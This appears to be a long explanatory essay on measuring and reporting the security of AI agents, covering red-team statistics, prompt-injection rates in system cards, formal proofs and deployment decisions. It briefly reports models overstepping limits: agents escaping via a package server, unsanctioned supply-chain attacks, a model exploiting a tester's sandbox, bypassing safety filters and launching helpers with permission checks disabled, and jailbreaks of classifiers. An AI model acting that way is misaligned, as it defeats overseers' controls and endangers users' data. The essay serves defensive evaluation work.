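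Ten out of 122 is not a reliable estimate of how often this would happen elsewhere. Some instructions wrongly led agents to believe the task had no legitimate solution, and the runs were not independent, because some agents reused accounts left by earlier ones. No agent tried to break out of the sandbox. The failure was in an old risk assessment. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and says it didn't revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved.

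Replacing any agent's model can have the same effect, even if the agent's permissions don't change. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned software supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

### Estimating the flaws that nobody has found

Fuzzers make so many small discoveries that the pattern can help estimate how much remains to be found. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies a method ecologists use to estimate how many species live in a forest after catching only some of the animals. There are probably more species to find if many have turned up only once, but few if nearly all have turned up dozens of times.

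In fuzzing, each input corresponds to an animal, and the path it takes through the program corresponds to its species. An input that causes a crash counts as a separate species. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input will belong to a new species is

U = f₁ / n

where *n* is the number of inputs so far and f₁ is the number of species seen exactly once. To see why, remove one of the *n* inputs at random and treat it as the next one. It would be new only if no other input belonged to its species, and the chance of picking such an input is f₁/n.

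Böhme ran a fuzzer called AFL on a widely used image library for a week. It never produced a crash. These are the figures from the first day:

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths seen exactly twice | 70 | 42 |
| Chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
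| Estimated share of reachable paths found | 77.6% | 97.9% |

A crash would be a new species, so the chance that the next input causes a crash is at most the chance in the fourth row. Böhme presents this as a partial answer to Dijkstra, because a clean run can show that bugs are absent with a certain likelihood. He also cites Hamlet and Taylor's opposing argument that no clean run, however long, justifies any degree of confidence. The estimate does justify confidence about the next input, but it doesn't give the probability that the program is free of flaws. At 0.8 in a million, AFL could still find a new path about every 15 minutes on average.

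The last row comes from a related formula. If the fuzzer has found S paths, and f₂ of them have appeared exactly twice, the estimated total is approximately

S + f₁² / (2f₂)

After 24 hours, the estimated total was roughly 5,200 paths, but AFL had found 5,392 by the end of the week. AFL keeps any input that reaches a new path and makes variations on it, so one lucky discovery can open up a whole area of the program. The inputs are therefore not independent draws from one fixed distribution, a problem that Liyanage, Lee and colleagues call adaptive bias. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites later work by Böhme and others, who found that existing methods significantly underestimate the remaining risk for such fuzzers.

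The company that owns the office assistant could use the same arithmetic with an automated attacker. Suppose the attacker sends 10,000 emails and the company groups them by the sequence of tool calls each one caused. If 12 sequences occurred only once, the chance that the next email will cause a new sequence is about 0.12%. This estimate could help the company decide whether to keep that attacker running. Human testers usually make too few discoveries for such an estimate to be useful.

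The estimate doesn't apply to a different attacker, because it describes only the inputs that the old attacker tends to produce. Böhme limits his claims to what the fuzzer can generate from its starting files. A fuzzer that never builds a video frame with 65,536 slices would find fewer and fewer new paths in FFmpeg, and its estimated chance of a discovery would correctly fall towards zero. Mythos Preview could read the code, work out which case the programmers had overlooked and build a file that triggers it. Similarly, a tester who reads the gate's source code might try a calendar invitation that none of the 10,000 emails would have led to.

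### What repair achieves

Testing and repair are still useful. Carlini and colleagues write that in heavily audited programs, people have already found and fixed almost all the trivial bugs. Their thousand runs on OpenBSD produced several dozen findings, and the most serious was a way to crash the machine. An attacker less skilled than Mythos Preview would have found less.

Cunningham and colleagues have figures from before and after a repair. Attackers had learned to evade Anthropic's older classifiers by splitting up a forbidden request or disguising the answer. Anthropic responded with a classifier that reads the answer together with the request, and later with a cheaper two-stage version. A serious flaw here means an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions:

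| System | Queries by attackers | Serious flaws found | Flaws per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| Classifier that reads request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |

The rate fell by half, but the numbers are small. If the first two systems had been equally easy to break, a difference at least this large in favour of the newer one would have arisen by chance about 25% of the time. Combining the two newer systems lowers that figure to about 8%. Attacks also took longer: universal jailbreaks of the older classifiers took 27 hours each on average, while the only one found for the first replacement took 100 hours. The repairs probably helped, although outside experts later broke the two-stage version.

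Repair works best on a small component that changes rarely. If a gate checks only the tool and the recipient, engineers can fix every error they find and then retest every combination. A package server that handles many formats has far more places where flaws can go unnoticed, and each update can add new ones, even routine maintenance such as FFmpeg's 2010 reorganisation.

### How a clean result ages

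The office assistant's owner can include such changes in its estimate. After one clean campaign, the chance of an exploitable flaw was 14.6%. Suppose that each month's updates have a 2% chance of introducing one, which is an invented figure. If nobody tests the assistant again, the chance of at least one flaw after *t* months is

1 − (1 − 0.146) × 0.98ᵗ

After ten months, the probability that the system has a flaw is slightly above 30%, which was the company's estimate before any testing. After a year it is 33%. Another clean campaign at that point, with the same 60% chance of finding an existing flaw, would lower it to about 16%.

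A test result also becomes outdated when attackers improve. Better attackers don't add flaws, so the 14.6% doesn't change, but they are more likely to find a flaw that is already there. The old campaign also becomes weaker evidence of how much effort it takes to find one. If a much stronger model came out two months after the test, a yearly retest would be too late.

Some checks are quick enough to run after every change. A script can confirm that the container still has no route to the internet and that old exploits still fail. OpenAI now plans continuous attacks by its own models, because several unrelated changes can together open a gap that no engineer intended. For the assistant, a new model, a new permitted service or a major update to the package proxy would justify a new red-team campaign. So would the release of an attacker that finds planted flaws the previous team missed, even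 if the assistant had not changed.

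## Reporting the result

A customer who is deciding whether to rely on the office assistant will usually see only the company's report of the exercise. Suppose the report consists of one sentence: "No vulnerabilities were found." The customer can't tell whether experts spent four months attacking the assistant or a script sent it twenty emails. These are the details the customer needs:

| Item | What to report | How leaving it out misleads |
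|---|---|---|
| Claim and scope | The exact claim, what counts as a success, and the harms it excludes | Readers assume that a claim about stolen data also covers false summaries |
| Version and configuration | Model, rules, permitted services and safeguards, with dates | Customers may be using a different system from the one the testers attacked |
| Attackers | Their skills, tools, knowledge and starting point | Testers who could only send emails may never have reached the container |
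| Effort | Hours, attempts, and tokens or computing cost | A two-day test looks like a two-month one |
| Trial unit | Whether one trial is an email, a scenario or a campaign | One expert's 1,000 linked probes look like 1,000 separate tests |
| Counts and bounds | Successes and trials as whole numbers, with an upper bound | "0%" could mean none of ten or none of 10,000 |
| Positive controls | Planted flaws found, by component, and results with the defences off | A test that could not have found anything looks like a secure system |
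| Utility | Legitimate tasks completed, with and without the defences | A system that refuses everything looks secure |
| Near misses | Attacks that only the last safeguard stopped, and unexplained crashes | Readers don't learn how close an attack came |
| Fixes during the test | What changed, when, and how much testing followed | Days spent on the old version count towards the new one |
| Untested routes | Every known route that nobody attacked | Readers assume that the testers tried everything |
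| Funding | Who paid the testers, and who could edit the report | Readers can't allow for a conflict of interest |
| Expiry | A date, and the changes that would end the result's validity sooner | People cite the result for a system that no longer exists |

Even careful testers may not have the version that is released. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi points out that METR tested an early version of the model that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. A stronger early version makes a test of dangerous abilities more cautious, but it provides little evidence of how well the released model resists prompt injection. Damianakis and Psounis recorded versions and dates because a company can change or withdraw a model it hosts.

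Near misses are easy to leave out of a report because nothing was stolen. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic disclosed that the model had exploited a flaw in an outside tester's sandbox to read files it should not have reached. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity but still published it. Anthropic's monitoring also caught the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, and launching helper agents with permission checks disabled. Anthropic put these cases at fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. A count would be more useful, since that rate could still mean almost 100 cases in every million.

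A report also needs to cover every campaign, including those with results unfavorable to the company. Suppose the assistant has a flaw and each campaign has a 60% chance of finding it. If the company runs five independent campaigns, there is a 92% chance that at least one will miss the flaw, and the company could publish only that one. Registering the plan before the test starts makes it harder to hide the other campaigns.

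### Kaur's template

Kaur proposes a standard form with 22 fields, which a developer would fill in for each model and each kind of harm. The fields fall roughly into four groups:

- the harm, the method of attack and the trial unit;
- the number of trials and successes, how similar the trials were, and the resulting upper bounds;
- how often the method succeeds against systems known to be unsafe and against acceptable ones, and the likelihood ratio that follows;
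- how closely the test resembles real use, whether the result extends to reworded and new attacks, and what the developer may claim.

To fill in the claim, a developer looks up the number of trials in a table. If the unsafe rate in question is 1%, 458 prompts with no harmful response are enough to cut the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of ten, so a clean run of 520 prompts supports the claim. If the rate is one in 10,000, the same run supports only an upper bound of about one in 174, and Kaur wants developers to state that bound instead of writing that they observed no harmful outputs. For harms too rare for any practical benchmark, the developer would say that a clean result is not enough to decide whether the model is safe and name the other evidence it relies on.

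Developers already have most of this information when they run a test, but they seldom publish it. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from AI developers and found only one endpoint, or measured outcome, with an exact numerator and denominator for a harm rate. None of the documents gave enough detail to judge how much the trials depended on one another. Kaur calls the review preliminary, and it may understate what developers disclose now because it includes documents as old as Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2.

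The template suits a test that measures how often a model produces harmful text. A company with a constrained system would need to add the configuration of the gate and sandbox, the hours worked, utility, near misses and funding. It may also have to enter a rough upper limit in the field for how often attackers succeed against an acceptable system.

### Why success rates are hard to compare

A customer choosing between two assistants will compare their attack success rates. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, such a comparison is meaningful if both rates accurately measure comparable quantities. They found that published studies often define the rate ambiguously or leave out the code that computes it.

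Their main example is a study of two methods for jailbreaking Llama 2, an open model. The researchers reported that a new method succeeded on 89% of forbidden requests and an older one on 31%. For the new method, they generated 392 responses to each request, eight under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising one. For the older method, they generated a single response. Because the new method had so many more attempts, the two rates don't show which method is better.

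Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how much the extra chances matter. With one response per request, the success rate stayed at about 20% under most of the randomness settings they tried. With 49, it rose as the model's output became more random. In another test, they sent plain requests without a jailbreak up to 50 times each, and 83% succeeded. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study of the same model scored 88%, though that study used a different judge.

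Judges can distort a comparison even when they are equally accurate on both systems. In one of the paper's examples, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge labels 80% of each system's responses correctly. But it misses more successes on one system, which is measured at 46%, and raises more false alarms on the other, which is measured at 60%. Testers who want to correct such errors later need detailed records of every attempt.

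The published figures for GPT-5.6 show how much the choice of test matters. In OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection, reported by TechRepublic, attacks succeeded slightly more often against the Sol version (3.77%) than against Terra (3.32%) or Luna (2.94%). *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results on the Gray Swan benchmark, where attackers succeeded against Sol 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts. On that benchmark, Sol was more robust than the other versions. Both sets of figures may be accurate, but a customer looking for the most robust version would choose Luna based on the first set and Sol based on the second.

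Comparisons within one benchmark are safer because the attacks, the number of attempts and the judge are the same for every model. But they don't show how models handle techniques that the benchmark leaves out, so Damianakis and Psounis recommend publishing the range of techniques tested and the results for each type, as well as the overall rate. They also state the limit of their own replay test clearly. They replayed 351 attacks that had worked on an undefended agent, unchanged, with Progent's gate in place, and 7.7% succeeded. They describe this as a lower bound because the attacks had not adapted to the gate.

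### What recent system cards disclose

A system card is a developer's published description of a model and the tests run on it. Recent cards vary in how much a reader can calculate from them.

The Decoder reports from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Knowing the number of scenarios lets readers calculate a 95% upper bound of 2.3% on the success rate, if each scenario counts as one independent trial. According to the card, the zero applies to products with two extra safeguards, one that scans incoming data and one that blocks dangerous actions. Without them the rate was 3.7%, worse than the 0.93% for Claude Sonnet 5. The zero is therefore a result for the model and the safeguards together, although The Decoder's headline suggested that Opus 5 "may have solved" prompt injection in browsers.

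Anthropic's earlier card for Opus 4.6 separates results by type of environment, number of attempts and safeguards. According to VentureBeat, the success rate after 200 attempts on a graphical interface was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Anthropic's card for Opus 5.5 discloses that the model was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions, despite its good results on the prompt injection tests. According to Damianakis and Psounis, the card explains that training the model to resist instructions in tool results had made early versions more likely to follow instructions in text that a user pastes. An owner of the office assistant would want to know this, because employees paste strangers' text into their requests.

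Anthropic published rates for five models on the same scenarios in its sandbox tests of Mythos 5.2. The rate was 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. For the other three models, Help Net Security lists 21% for Mythos 5.1, 5.1% for Sonnet 5.5 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic also disclosed that Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which could partly explain its low rate.

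OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra reports a zero that is less useful because the number of cases is missing. The test, based on the Hugging Face incident, measured whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra did so in "0% of cases". The upper bound for Astra is 26% if there were ten cases, but 0.3% if there were 1,000. It is also unclear whether Astra's production safeguards were on. Six days after releasing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution to it that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The card's change log dates the addition, so readers who relied on the first version can see what changed.

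Google published a 14-page model card for Gemini 4 Argon and a separate 217-page safety report. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi quotes the card's statement that red-team results "satisfied required launch thresholds", which does not specify the thresholds. Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon* reports that the model followed hidden instructions in 0.7% of cases, but does not give the number of cases or attempts. The safety report has more detail, including results for an earlier model after 150 attempts and for a single attack technique. But thezvi often could not tell what the report's scores meant, and found that Google had compared Argon with different older models on different measures, so that Argon always came out ahead.

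### What official guidance asks for

The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to a reporting standard. For the most capable models, signatories send the EU's AI Office a report before release, with their evaluation results, their reasons for accepting the remaining risk and any reports by outside evaluators. They also include random samples of inputs and outputs so that officials can check some of the scoring. Signatories must update the report if later events undermine its reasoning. Anthropic says its compliance framework covers the code, along with a Californian law on frontier AI. A company that builds an office assistant on someone else's model normally falls outside the code, but could adopt the same practices.

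The UK AI Security Institute published principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse in 2025. A developer following these principles states what its safeguards must achieve, describes them, collects evidence that they are sufficient, plans how to reassess them after release, and explains why the evidence and the plan are good enough. The principles concern users who misuse a model rather than strangers who hijack an agent, but the steps apply equally well to a policy gate.

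The most relevant US advice comes from a test published in January 2025 by the US AI Safety Institute (later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI), part of NIST. Using AgentDojo, its staff raised the success rate against an agent from 11% with the strongest existing attack to 81% with the strongest new one. Repeating the attacks 25 times raised the average rate from 57% to 80%. The institute recommended testing with adaptive attacks, repeating attempts, and reporting results separately for each of the attacker's goals, because an average can hide a high success rate on the most harmful one.

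### Publishing without helping attackers

Some items on the checklist could help an attacker. An unfixed exploit is the clearest case, but an attacker could also use a list of untested routes to decide where to look, and a near miss to learn which safeguard is the last one left. The hours worked, the trial unit, the counts and the source of funding reveal almost nothing an attacker could use, so a company can't reasonably cite security as its reason for withholding them.

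Security researchers commonly delay publishing exploits. The person who finds a flaw tells the owner privately, then publishes the details after a repair or at a set deadline, often 90 days. Without a deadline, the owner could postpone both indefinitely. The drawback is that customers keep using the system without knowing about the flaw. In the meantime, the company can publish a cryptographic hash of the full report, a short code computed from the text that would almost certainly change if the text did. Readers can later use the hash to check that the published report is the original.

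Damianakis and Psounis released their generated attacks so that other researchers could score them again. But developers can train against published attacks, so a later clean result may show only that the model was trained on those attacks. Kaur therefore wants independent bodies to keep some test sets private and control who can use them.

Companies can also publish a redacted report, as with Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which includes a section on the scope of its redactions. Readers can't judge whether the missing parts would change the conclusion. An independent reviewer with full access can judge this by reading the original records and repeating some of the attacks, then publish an opinion on whether the public version is fair. Kaur would also have reviewers judge whether the test could support the claim.

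Under this arrangement, readers have to trust the reviewer instead of the company, so the reviewer's terms matter. The company should be able to remove secrets but not criticism from the reviewer's opinion, and payment should not depend on the conclusion. METR disclosed its terms when it published its investigation at OpenAI, so readers could take them into account.

### A better report on the office assistant

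Suppose the company behind "No vulnerabilities were found" had sent 520 scripted emails, run three expert campaigns without a successful attack, and seen one team find six of ten planted flaws. With some invented details, it could have written this for its customers:

> We tested whether an outsider who can email employees and has read the gate's rules could get any of the contents of an employee's mailbox or files out of the company with less than 40 working days of expert effort. No attack succeeded. We did not test for misleading summaries, damage to calendars or attacks by employees. The results apply to version 2.1, with the model, rules, container and package proxy in use from 1 March. The first nine days of the first campaign used version 2.0. On the ninth day, a tester reading the gate's code noticed that it did not check calendar invitations. Nobody had used this gap to get data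 out, and version 2.1 closes it. A script sent 520 emails to version 2.1, using 52 tricks in ten wordings each, and none got data out. The 95% upper bound on the success rate of similar emails is 0.57% if they are independent, or about 0.8% if we allow for a modest similarity between wordings. The model obeyed 35 of the emails, and the gate blocked all 35 resulting messages. With the gate and network restrictions off, 37 of the emails got data out. Three separate teams also spent 40 working days each attacking the assistant. They had the source code, could run their own code in the container and could send their own requests to the gate. Each campaign counts as one trial, so the number of campaigns alone does not rule out a 63% chance that another such team would succeed. One team also searched a copy with ten planted flaws and found six (95% interval 26% to 88%). It found all four in the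 gate and both in the container's settings, but missed two in the package proxy, one in the isolation software and one side channel. We did not give the other two teams this test. Our results are therefore evidence about the gate and the container's settings, but provide little evidence about the proxy, the isolation software or side channels. One team crashed the proxy twice, and we do not yet know why. Nobody tested whether employees would release a message that the gate had held back. The assistant completed 88 of 100 ordinary office tasks, against 94 with the gate off. We paid the teams by the day, with a bonus for a working exploit. An outside reviewer read the full records and confirmed that this summary is fair. The result expires on 1 September, or earlier if we change the model, loosen a rule, permit another service or make a major update to the proxy.

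The public version could leave out the proxy crashes until engineers have explained and fixed them, provided it states that the company has withheld something and gives a date for publishing it.

The longer report shows that the original sentence was false, since a tester found a vulnerability, though only by reading the code. It also lets readers draw conclusions that the company did not. Only two teams spent the full 40 days on version 2.1, because the first had 31 days left after the fix. The 520 emails tested the gate only 35 times, so even if those tests were independent, the upper bound on its failure rate against similar messages is about 8%. A team found all six planted flaws in the gate and the container's settings, but with so few flaws, its true chance of finding one like them could be as low as 54%.

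## Combining the result with other evidence and deciding what to deploy

A customer can learn a lot about the office assistant's gate from the longer report, but very little about its package proxy. Another campaign by a similar team would not fill that gap, so the company needs other kinds of evidence. A mathematical proof covers every input that meets its assumptions, including inputs no attacker thought of. A configuration check shows whether the running system has the limits the team tested, and monitoring can reveal failures after release.

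### What a proof covers

The best-known proof of this kind is for seL4, the operating-system core that Spectre attacked by a route the proof didn't cover. The main theorem is that seL4's C code does what its specification describes and nothing more. On some processors, further proofs extend this to the compiled code and show that a program running on seL4 can't change another program's data, block its access to resources or read its information without authorisation.

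The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional defect in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code since researchers completed the proof in 2009. Over the same period, people found small defects in every class of code that the proof leaves out. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the excluded code, which on Arm processors includes about 340 lines of assembly and 1,200 lines of start-up code. The proof also depends on correct hardware and on devices that don't overwrite the core's memory, and it doesn't cover leaks through timing.

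Andronick's *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* warns that some configurations of seL4 have no proof, and that verifying the core doesn't verify the system built on it. Even if the office assistant ran on seL4, a gate that didn't check calendar invitations would still let bank details leak.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with a company called Theorem, in which Claude took a few weeks to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Proofs like this used to take experts years. The researchers started from existing fuzz tests and turned each one into a statement about every input, not just those a fuzzer generates. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that at 239 entry points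 the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion, for any input under 64 MB. A small, separate program checked the proofs.

A proof of this kind would have to cover the rare video frame that FFmpeg's fuzzers never produced, if the file was under the size limit.

In the proofs, each program runs on a single thread, on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and a simplified version of Linux. Most office servers use other processors, so they run different compiled code. Claude also patched some libraries, and a proof about a patched library doesn't cover the older copy on a company's server.

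The property is also narrow. A package proxy that never crashes could still forward a request to an attacker's website, which is roughly how agents first got out through OpenAI's package server. Metz points out more generally in *Cyber Defence* that someone must first specify how a program should behave, and that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong in use.

### Proofs about agents

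*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) extends CaMeL by checking the agent's whole plan before any tool runs. It turns the plan into a diagram of every order in which the steps could happen, and a standard program called a model checker tests the diagram against a list of rules.

In one of their examples, the plan reads messages from a channel, asks the quarantined model to find Bob's address in them, and sends a message to that address. The relevant rule is

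AG(call_send_direct_message ⇒ recipient_trusted)

where AG means "at every step of every possible run". The address came from text that a stranger could have written, so the plan breaks the rule. The checker returns the sequence of steps that breaks it, and the planning model uses this to write another plan.

CaMeLoT fully reproduced 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies for AgentDojo. Most of the others depend on facts known only when the plan runs, such as who can read a shared file, so CaMeL still has to check them. In a comparison on AgentDojo's 97 tasks without attacks, the plan failed to do what the user wanted under both systems in 22 cases. The systems agreed on whether to allow the plan in 59 of the other 75. CaMeLoT can reject safe plans because it treats any data of doubtful origin as untrusted and ignores the conditions that control branches and loops.

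The checker also covers only the calls to tools, not what the tools do afterward. If a plan adds an outside guest to a meeting, it checks the call to the calendar tool but not the email that the calendar service then sends. A rule about outgoing email would pass the check for every possible run, even if that email carried the bank details to the guest.

Garby and colleagues proved a property of the program that runs the agent, so it applies to any plan. Their property is a form of noninterference: if two runs differ only in data that an observer may not see, the observer should not be able to tell them apart. A language model's replies are partly random, so the theorem compares probabilities. Let μ and ν be the probabilities of what the observer sees with two different secrets. If every run finishes, μ and ν are equal. Otherwise,

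Δ(μ, ν) ≤ [d(μ) + d(ν)] / 2

where Δ measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, from 0 to 1, and d is the chance that a run doesn't finish. If the policy checks stop 2% of runs when a customer's balance is low and 4% when it is high, the distance is at most 0.03. An attacker who can trigger many runs could still add up these small differences.

The theorem holds whatever code the model writes, but it requires correct labels on incoming data. A program can also deliberately accept untrusted data for a particular purpose. The researchers proved that this doesn't weaken the protection of secrets, but it does let the data influence actions. The two attacks that succeeded against their agent used files that the user had told it to obey, so they don't contradict the theorem.

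### Attacking the assumptions

A red team can use a list of assumptions to decide where to look. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack on lean-zip, a file-compression program. Ten AI agents wrote the program and proved it correct in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. One of the main theorems about lean-zip is that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original.

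The blogger removed the theorems and documentation, so that the attacker wouldn't give up early, and had Claude attack what remained. In about 19 hours and 105 million fuzzing runs, Claude found no memory errors in the program's own code, but it did find two bugs outside the proofs:

- The part that reads the headers of ZIP files had no theorems. A 156-byte file that claimed to contain several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.
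- Lean's runtime, the supporting code beneath every Lean program, added 24 bytes to a requested size without checking for overflow. For a request of 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the total wrapped round to 23, so the runtime reserved 23 bytes and then allowed a far larger read into them.

Garby and colleagues also wrote their agent software in Lean, so their guarantee depends on the runtime that contains the second bug. To exploit the bug, an attacker would need some way to make the software request such a large read.

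seL4's developers test in a similar way. They run hundreds of tests for every code change, aimed at the hardware interfaces, the configurations without proofs, and whether the specification describes what people actually want. The company could likewise ask its next team to spend less time on the gate's 1,200 combinations of tool and recipient, which a script has already checked, and more on whether anything else can affect the gate's decision.

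### Checking the running system

A proof or a clean red-team campaign applies only to a system with the same settings. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* reports on an Anthropic study of 25 widely used projects, which together had more than 17,000 configuration options. In 162 cases, the software accepted a combination of settings whose effect its documentation didn't explain, and some of these combinations switched off security controls. In one project, one setting required clients to prove their identity with a certificate, but a second, meant only to delay that check, disabled it. Nobody noticed for more than two decades.

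For the office assistant, a script could compare the live rules, container settings and software versions with those in the test report. The script should also try a few forbidden actions from inside each running container, such as opening an outside web page, because two settings that look correct can conflict.

A company that rents a model over the internet can't see which model answers its requests. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes software that produces a cryptographic proof that a particular model generated a particular reply. Checking the proof for a 1,024-token request takes about 17 seconds. Producing proofs takes about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary use, so for now the software is better suited to occasional checks than to proving every reply. Anthropic warns that its paper, its formal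 proof and the running code may not match exactly.

Monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted, but logs that show no problems, like years without an incident, are weak evidence of security. The unique strings in the test mailboxes can also help with monitoring if staff regularly leak one deliberately to check that the alarm works. Staff also need to decide in advance who may stop the system. At OpenAI, an alert led staff to the test a week before the package server failed, and they let the test continue.

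### Putting the evidence together

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides the main claim into smaller claims that together imply it, and gives the evidence and assumptions for each. For the office assistant's claim about stolen mail and files, part of it might look like this:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
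| The gate blocks every call that its rules forbid | A script tried all 1,200 combinations; three campaigns found no way through | The decision depends on something besides tool and recipient |
| Every message out passes through the gate | A tester read the code and found the gap for calendar invitations, now closed | Another tool also sends messages |
| Code cannot escape from the container | One team found both planted flaws in the settings | The team missed the planted flaw in the isolation software |
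| The proxy allows only package downloads | Very little, since the team missed both planted flaws | The proxy has a flaw that nobody has found |
| The running system matches the tested one | A daily configuration check | Someone changes a setting between checks |

If the claim about the proxy is false, the main claim may be false too, however strong the evidence about the gate.

People often overestimate the strength of a security argument based on several layers of defense by treating the layers as independent. Suppose the gate and the network restrictions each fail to stop one attack in 100. If the failures are independent, both layers fail together once in 10,000 attacks. If instead a fifth of each layer's failures have a shared cause, such as a wrong entry in a list of approved addresses that both use, they fail together about once in 480 attacks.

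Different kinds of evidence can also share a weakness. If engineers base a red-team exercise, a proof and a set of monitoring rules on the same incomplete list of routes, all three can miss the routes left off it. Kaur gives a mathematical limit for a similar case. When several results all depend on one bottleneck, together they can't provide more evidence than passes through it. For example, if 10% of unsafe models would recognise every test and behave well, no number of clean tests can cut the odds that a model is unsafe by more than a factor of ten.

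Combining methods helps only where they differ. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written Lean's proof checker in several languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another. Agreement between the versions is good evidence that a proof is valid. However, they all check the same theorem, so if it leaves out calendar invitations, none of them will detect the omission.

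### When to deploy

Kaur gives a rule for turning the remaining risk into a decision. Let *p* be the chance that the system has a serious flaw. Deploying has an expected cost of *p* times the cost of a missed flaw. Waiting has an expected cost of 1 − *p* times the cost of delay, because the delay is unnecessary only if the system is sound. The company should deploy when the first is no larger than the second, which means

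p / (1 − p) ≤ cost of delay / cost of a missed flaw

The left-hand side is the odds of a flaw. After three clean campaigns by teams that shared a blind spot, the chance of a flaw was 12.5%, or odds of 1 to 7, so deployment is justified only if a missed flaw would do at most seven times as much harm as the delay. With three independent campaigns, the chance was 2.7%, which raises the limit to about 36 times.

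Suppose a delay would cost £50,000 and a theft would cost £4 million. If there is a flaw, there is a one-in-four chance that someone exploits it before the company fixes it, so a missed flaw costs £1 million on average, or 20 times the cost of the delay. Given the same test results, the company should deploy if the campaigns were independent and wait if they shared the blind spot.

The rule also determines how much evidence the company needs. With a 30% initial chance of a flaw and a cost ratio of 20, clean results must cut the odds of a flaw by a factor of about 8.6. Three clean, independent campaigns are enough if each has a 60% chance of finding a flaw. If that chance is only 26%, the low end of the estimate from the planted flaws, the company needs eight. If no team can find a third of the possible flaws, clean campaigns cannot cut the odds by more than a factor of three, however many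 the company runs.

The starting estimate of 30% is itself a guess, and it makes a large difference:

| Chance of a flaw before testing | Highest acceptable cost ratio: three independent campaigns | Highest acceptable cost ratio: a third of flaws invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 141 | 27 |
| 30% | 36 | 7 |
| 50% | 16 | 3 |

If a missed flaw would cost only twice as much as the delay, the company can deploy under every assumption in the table. If it would cost 200 times as much, the company should wait under all of them. At a ratio of 20, the answer depends on the assumptions, so the company should try to narrow them before it decides. It may do best to spend its money on the specialist in network services and isolation software, because a clean result from that specialist would raise the limit from about 7 to about 35.

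The costs are as uncertain as the probabilities. A company can usually estimate the cost of a month's delay, but it may have no record of a comparable theft. It also has a reason to choose a low figure for the theft, because much of the harm would fall on the people whose bank statements leaked. The rule gives a sensible answer only if the cost of a missed flaw includes their losses. The rule also uses averages, so a company that couldn't survive one large theft should demand a lower chance of a flaw than the rule allows.

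### Removing a permission

The company can also reduce the cost of a missed flaw. Suppose the assistant can read ten years of each employee's email, and the company limits it to the last 30 days. The chance of a flaw is still 12.5%, but a thief would get far less email. If the average cost of a missed flaw falls from £1 million to £200,000, that cost is now four times the cost of the delay, below the limit of seven. The company can then deploy without claiming that a flaw is any less likely.

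If the assistant completed 88 of 100 ordinary tasks before the change and seven of those needed older messages, it now completes 81. The company should compare the value of those seven tasks with £100,000, which is the £800,000 reduction in expected loss from a missed flaw multiplied by the 12.5% chance that there is one. The assistant could still complete some of those tasks if employees attached the older messages.

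The new limit must not depend on the gate, which might fail. If the gate enforces the 30-day rule, an attacker who gets past it can read all ten years of mail. It would be safer for the mail server to give the assistant a login that can't open older messages, and staff can test this by trying to open one with that login.

If the company removed the package proxy, as OpenAI eventually did with its package server, a theft would be less likely and less damaging. The company could install the most commonly used libraries in the container and close the container's network connection. Anthropic's study of the 25 projects recommends this approach because it reduces the risk from every unknown flaw in the removed code. After the study, the developers of OpenSSH, a widely used program for remote access, prevented users who hadn't logged in from reaching about 20% of its code.

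Earlier clean results usually still apply after such a removal, since attackers can't do anything through the assistant that they couldn't do before. The exception is when employees change how they work. If they can no longer get a library through the assistant, some may download it themselves and paste in code from a stranger's website, so the company should ask which libraries they need before turning off the proxy.
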